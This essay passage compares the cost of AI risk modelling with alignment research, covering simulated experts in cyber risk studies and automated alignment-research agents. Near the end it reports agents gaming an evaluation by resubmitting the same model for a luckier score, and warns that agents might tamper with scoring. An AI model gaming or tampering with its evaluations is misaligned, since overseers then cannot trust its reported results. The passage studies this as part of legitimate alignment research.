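Suppose a risk is the product of four independent quantities, and experts' estimates of them are typically wrong by factors of 10, 3, 2 and 1.5 (invented figures). On a logarithmic scale, the variances add, and the first quantity accounts for 74% of the total. An evaluation that reduced the typical error in the first quantity from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce the typical error in the whole estimate from a factor of about 15 to about 6. One that measured the fourth quantity perfectly would barely improve the estimate. If both evaluations took a year, the team should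 do the one on the first quantity.

This comparison requires a separate estimate for each factor, and producing those estimates takes a lot of expert time. In the discussion of SaferAI's post, a commenter called Fabien suggested asking experts directly for the total damage they expected. He thought this would be more accurate, because multiplying separate factors misses important effects. For example, attacks may increase sharply once they become profitable, and defenders may spend more as their losses rise. SaferAI's researchers conceded that their model handles such effects badly, but replied that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. They would like to try both approaches, but don't yet have enough of the cybersecurity experts' time.

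This kind of discovery has a precedent in nuclear power. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety. Regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures, but the study found that most of the risk came from events that seemed minor. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 developed in this way. The Commission partially rejected the study's findings that same year, so a risk model can point to the right problem without changing what people work on.

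There seems to be no documented case yet of an AI evaluator cancelling or commissioning a test because of a risk model. The closest example is SaferAI's decision to look beyond its two benchmarks after experts questioned their relevance, and that decision created more work. If a future risk model made some evaluations unnecessary, alignment research would gain only if the evaluators or their funding moved to alignment. At a company with a release deadline, the evaluators might start on the next evaluation instead.

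## How automation changes both sides of the comparison

SaferAI used language models instead of people to estimate uplift in eight of its nine cyber scenarios. If this works well, risk modelling needs fewer specialists, and what they would otherwise have done matters less. But AI companies are also automating parts of alignment research, which changes how much alignment research loses when a researcher leaves.

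### How a language model stands in for an expert

A simulated expert is a language model prompted with a role, some evidence and a question. A modeller might tell it to answer as a malware analyst, summarise what an AI system can do, and ask how likely a criminal with that system would be to write working malware. The modeller then repeats the question with other roles and pools the answers.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built a whole Delphi study this way. Their five simulated experts include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons. Another language model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and main arguments, leaving out who made them. The simulated experts then revise their answers, and the final estimate is the average.

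Nobody knows the true probability that a criminal with a given AI system will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their method on published results for AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other results and a description of each agent. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which SaferAI also used, and CyberGym, which covers 1,507 software flaws. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between estimates and real results ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 (1 would be perfect) for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

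Some of this is easier than it looks, because on BountyBench, predicting the average score for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Cybench is a better test, because the correlation was close to zero or negative when the simulated experts saw only anonymous numbers, and rose above 0.85 when they also had descriptions. The models hadn't just memorised the answers, since their typical error was 13 to 19 percentage points when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the Cybench results without any context, compared with less than 5 in the main test.

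A later version of the paper also checks calibration by grouping similar estimates and comparing each group's average with the real success rate. On CyberGym, the average gap was between 2.1 and 4.5 points for the five models tested, which is small but more than chance would explain. The gaps on the other two benchmarks could be due to chance, but each of those results is based on only 40 tasks, so the check could easily have missed an error of three or four points.

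Automation can greatly reduce the time a Delphi study takes. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to rerun a SaferAI study that had asked each of nine human specialists for up to a month of part-time work. GPT-5.1 took less than 11 minutes and cost about $11. Claude Opus 4.1 took about as long and cost $76.

### Where simulated and human experts differ

Murray and colleagues used a simpler method for SaferAI's cyber models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different roles and collected one round of estimates, because a second round hadn't noticeably improved them in early experiments. They could compare these estimates with human ones for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

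The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, which could mean that the five roles were too similar.

Low estimates of several quantities compound. If simulated experts gave half the human figure for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, their total would be one eighth of the human total, even if both groups agreed about the chance of success. In SaferAI's comparison, human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk from AI were sometimes more than ten times larger than those of simulated experts. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the two groups differed most about the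 most capable AI systems, which regulators worry about most.

Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the same study shows that the direction of the error depends on the language model, so scaling the simulated estimates up would not reliably correct it. The table gives the median estimates after the final round for attackers whose AI system can do the hardest benchmark task.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
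|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. A modeller who used Opus would therefore predict about 19 times as many attempts as one who used GPT-5.1. Both models' written reasons include the same limits on criminals, such as law enforcement, and don't explain the large gap.

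Another of the rerun's disagreements came from an ambiguous question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The experts were then asked for the average ransom. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000. Discussion made the Opus panel's answer worse, because the one simulated expert that had used the higher figure lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others disagreed.

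A reviewer could easily have missed this, because the $165,000 appeared only in the model's longer reasoning and not in the Opus panel's written explanations. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. To reword it, they had to understand the risk model well enough to notice that $165,000 answered a different question.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

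Simulated experts could agree closely with human experts while both are badly wrong. For example, the human experts might estimate that 30 groups will launch a certain attack and the simulated experts might estimate 27, when the true number turns out to be 200. This could easily happen because language models learn from the same threat reports and news articles that human experts read. Forecasters and AI experts have already made a shared mistake of this kind by underestimating AI progress.

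Human panels sometimes disagree with each other too. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels estimated the chance that someone using AI would succeed in developing malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz report that GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from the first panel's, so they must have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel's. Nobody knows which panel was right.

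Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmarks and sensitivity to evidence as tests that a reliable estimator has to pass, but they don't claim that passing them proves an estimate of real-world risk correct. The two papers aren't fully independent, since Mario Fritz is an author of both.

Adding more simulated experts helps less than adding more people. If each estimate has a typical error of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* estimates has a typical error of

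σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *k*).

If one expert's error is σ, averaging five independent experts reduces it to 0.45σ. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 0.96σ, so the other four experts add almost nothing. The true correlation between simulated experts is unknown, but it is probably high when they all use the same language model. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the average answers moved by only two or three percentage points. Using models from several companies would probably add more variety than giving the same model more roles.

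### Automated alignment research

Anthropic has tested AI agents that do alignment research with little human help. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), published a month later, introduces a study of the more open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

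*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model each method closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents closed 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. However, when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

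In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Anthropic's blog has the same work under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small AI model and shared their results for up to 48 hours. They were trying to increase

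share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap to 100%. For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

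Twenty-eight human researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. Luck also inflates the agents' result, which was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The best of four human ideas would gain only about 3 points from luck. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have done better than these 28.

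Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. But the $4 covers only language model use. The $22 in the earlier study also includes the computing power for experiments, so it is a better guide to the full cost.

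Both studies used problems with a score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research has no such score. Where people find it hard to judge the work, agents may produce convincing results with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A company could then wrongly believe that its next model is safe.

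### What happens to the cost of each worker

A junior researcher who mostly runs experiments within someone else's research agenda does the kind of work these agents do best. In the earlier illustrative table, a year of a junior's time in alignment was worth 0.5. If agents reduced that to 0.2 and the diversion share stayed at 0.05, a junior's year on risk modelling would take only 0.01 researcher-years from alignment research, less than half the previous figure.

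A senior researcher might become more valuable, because one person could direct dozens of agents. If the value of a senior's year rose from 2 to 3 and the diversion share stayed at 0.81, the opportunity cost would rise from 1.62 to 2.43, about 240 times the junior's.

The evidence for this second change is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each started with a different research direction, which suggests that someone with good judgement can help them. But Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own had similar results. If agents can also choose what to try, a senior researcher's ideas for well-defined problems may lose value. People would still have to choose the problems and decide what counts as success. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to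 move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

Risk modelling also needs people who can design evaluations. A benchmark for deception, for example, would be useful for both a loss-of-control model and an alignment agent. So automation could increase competition for evaluation designers even as it reduces the need for people to run experiments, unless the same evaluations can be used for both.

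On the risk-modelling side, replacing human estimators frees very little time for alignment research. If language models replaced five of the six outsiders in the earlier mixed team of ten, the team's opportunity cost would fall only from 2.58 researcher-years to 2.53. The share of outsiders would also fall, from six in ten to one in five. That would weaken the argument that the team takes little from alignment research because most of its members come from other professions.

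If automation makes estimates easier to produce, people may also build many more models, and alignment research could lose more time in total even though each scenario takes less work. Suppose a dual-skilled specialist needs two weeks to check the simulated estimates for one scenario. Checking nine scenarios would take 18 weeks, and alignment would lose about 0.08 researcher-years, using the earlier value of 0.24 per year of specialist time. Checking a hundred would take almost four years, and alignment would lose about 0.92 researcher-years.

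### Competition for computing power and review

Simulated experts use very little computing power. The experiments that Lorenz and Fritz report cost about $530 in total, which would pay for about 24 hours of one agent's work at Wen and colleagues' rate. A risk-modelling team that used language models only for estimates would need very little of an alignment lab's computing budget.

Testing how AI systems behave can cost far more. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tasks without any misbehaviour. If each task took an agent a full day at $4 an hour, the test would cost about $2.9 million, enough to employ seven alignment researchers for a year at the salary cost assumed earlier. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, so alignment researchers may need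 long tests like this too. At an AI company, the risk modelling and alignment teams might have to share a fixed amount of computing power. If a risk model needed its own tests, they would then delay alignment experiments even if the company had plenty of money.

Review is harder to expand than computing power. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods and wrote a short paper on each. A researcher who spent half an hour on every paper would need 20 working weeks to read them all. Language models did most of the checking, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring.

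SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert check all its simulated estimates for implausible values. The reviewer of a cyber risk model can be someone who would never have worked on alignment. But a model of deceptive alignment needs a reviewer who can tell when a plausible account of an AI system's behaviour is wrong, and an alignment lab would want the same person to check its AI agents' research.
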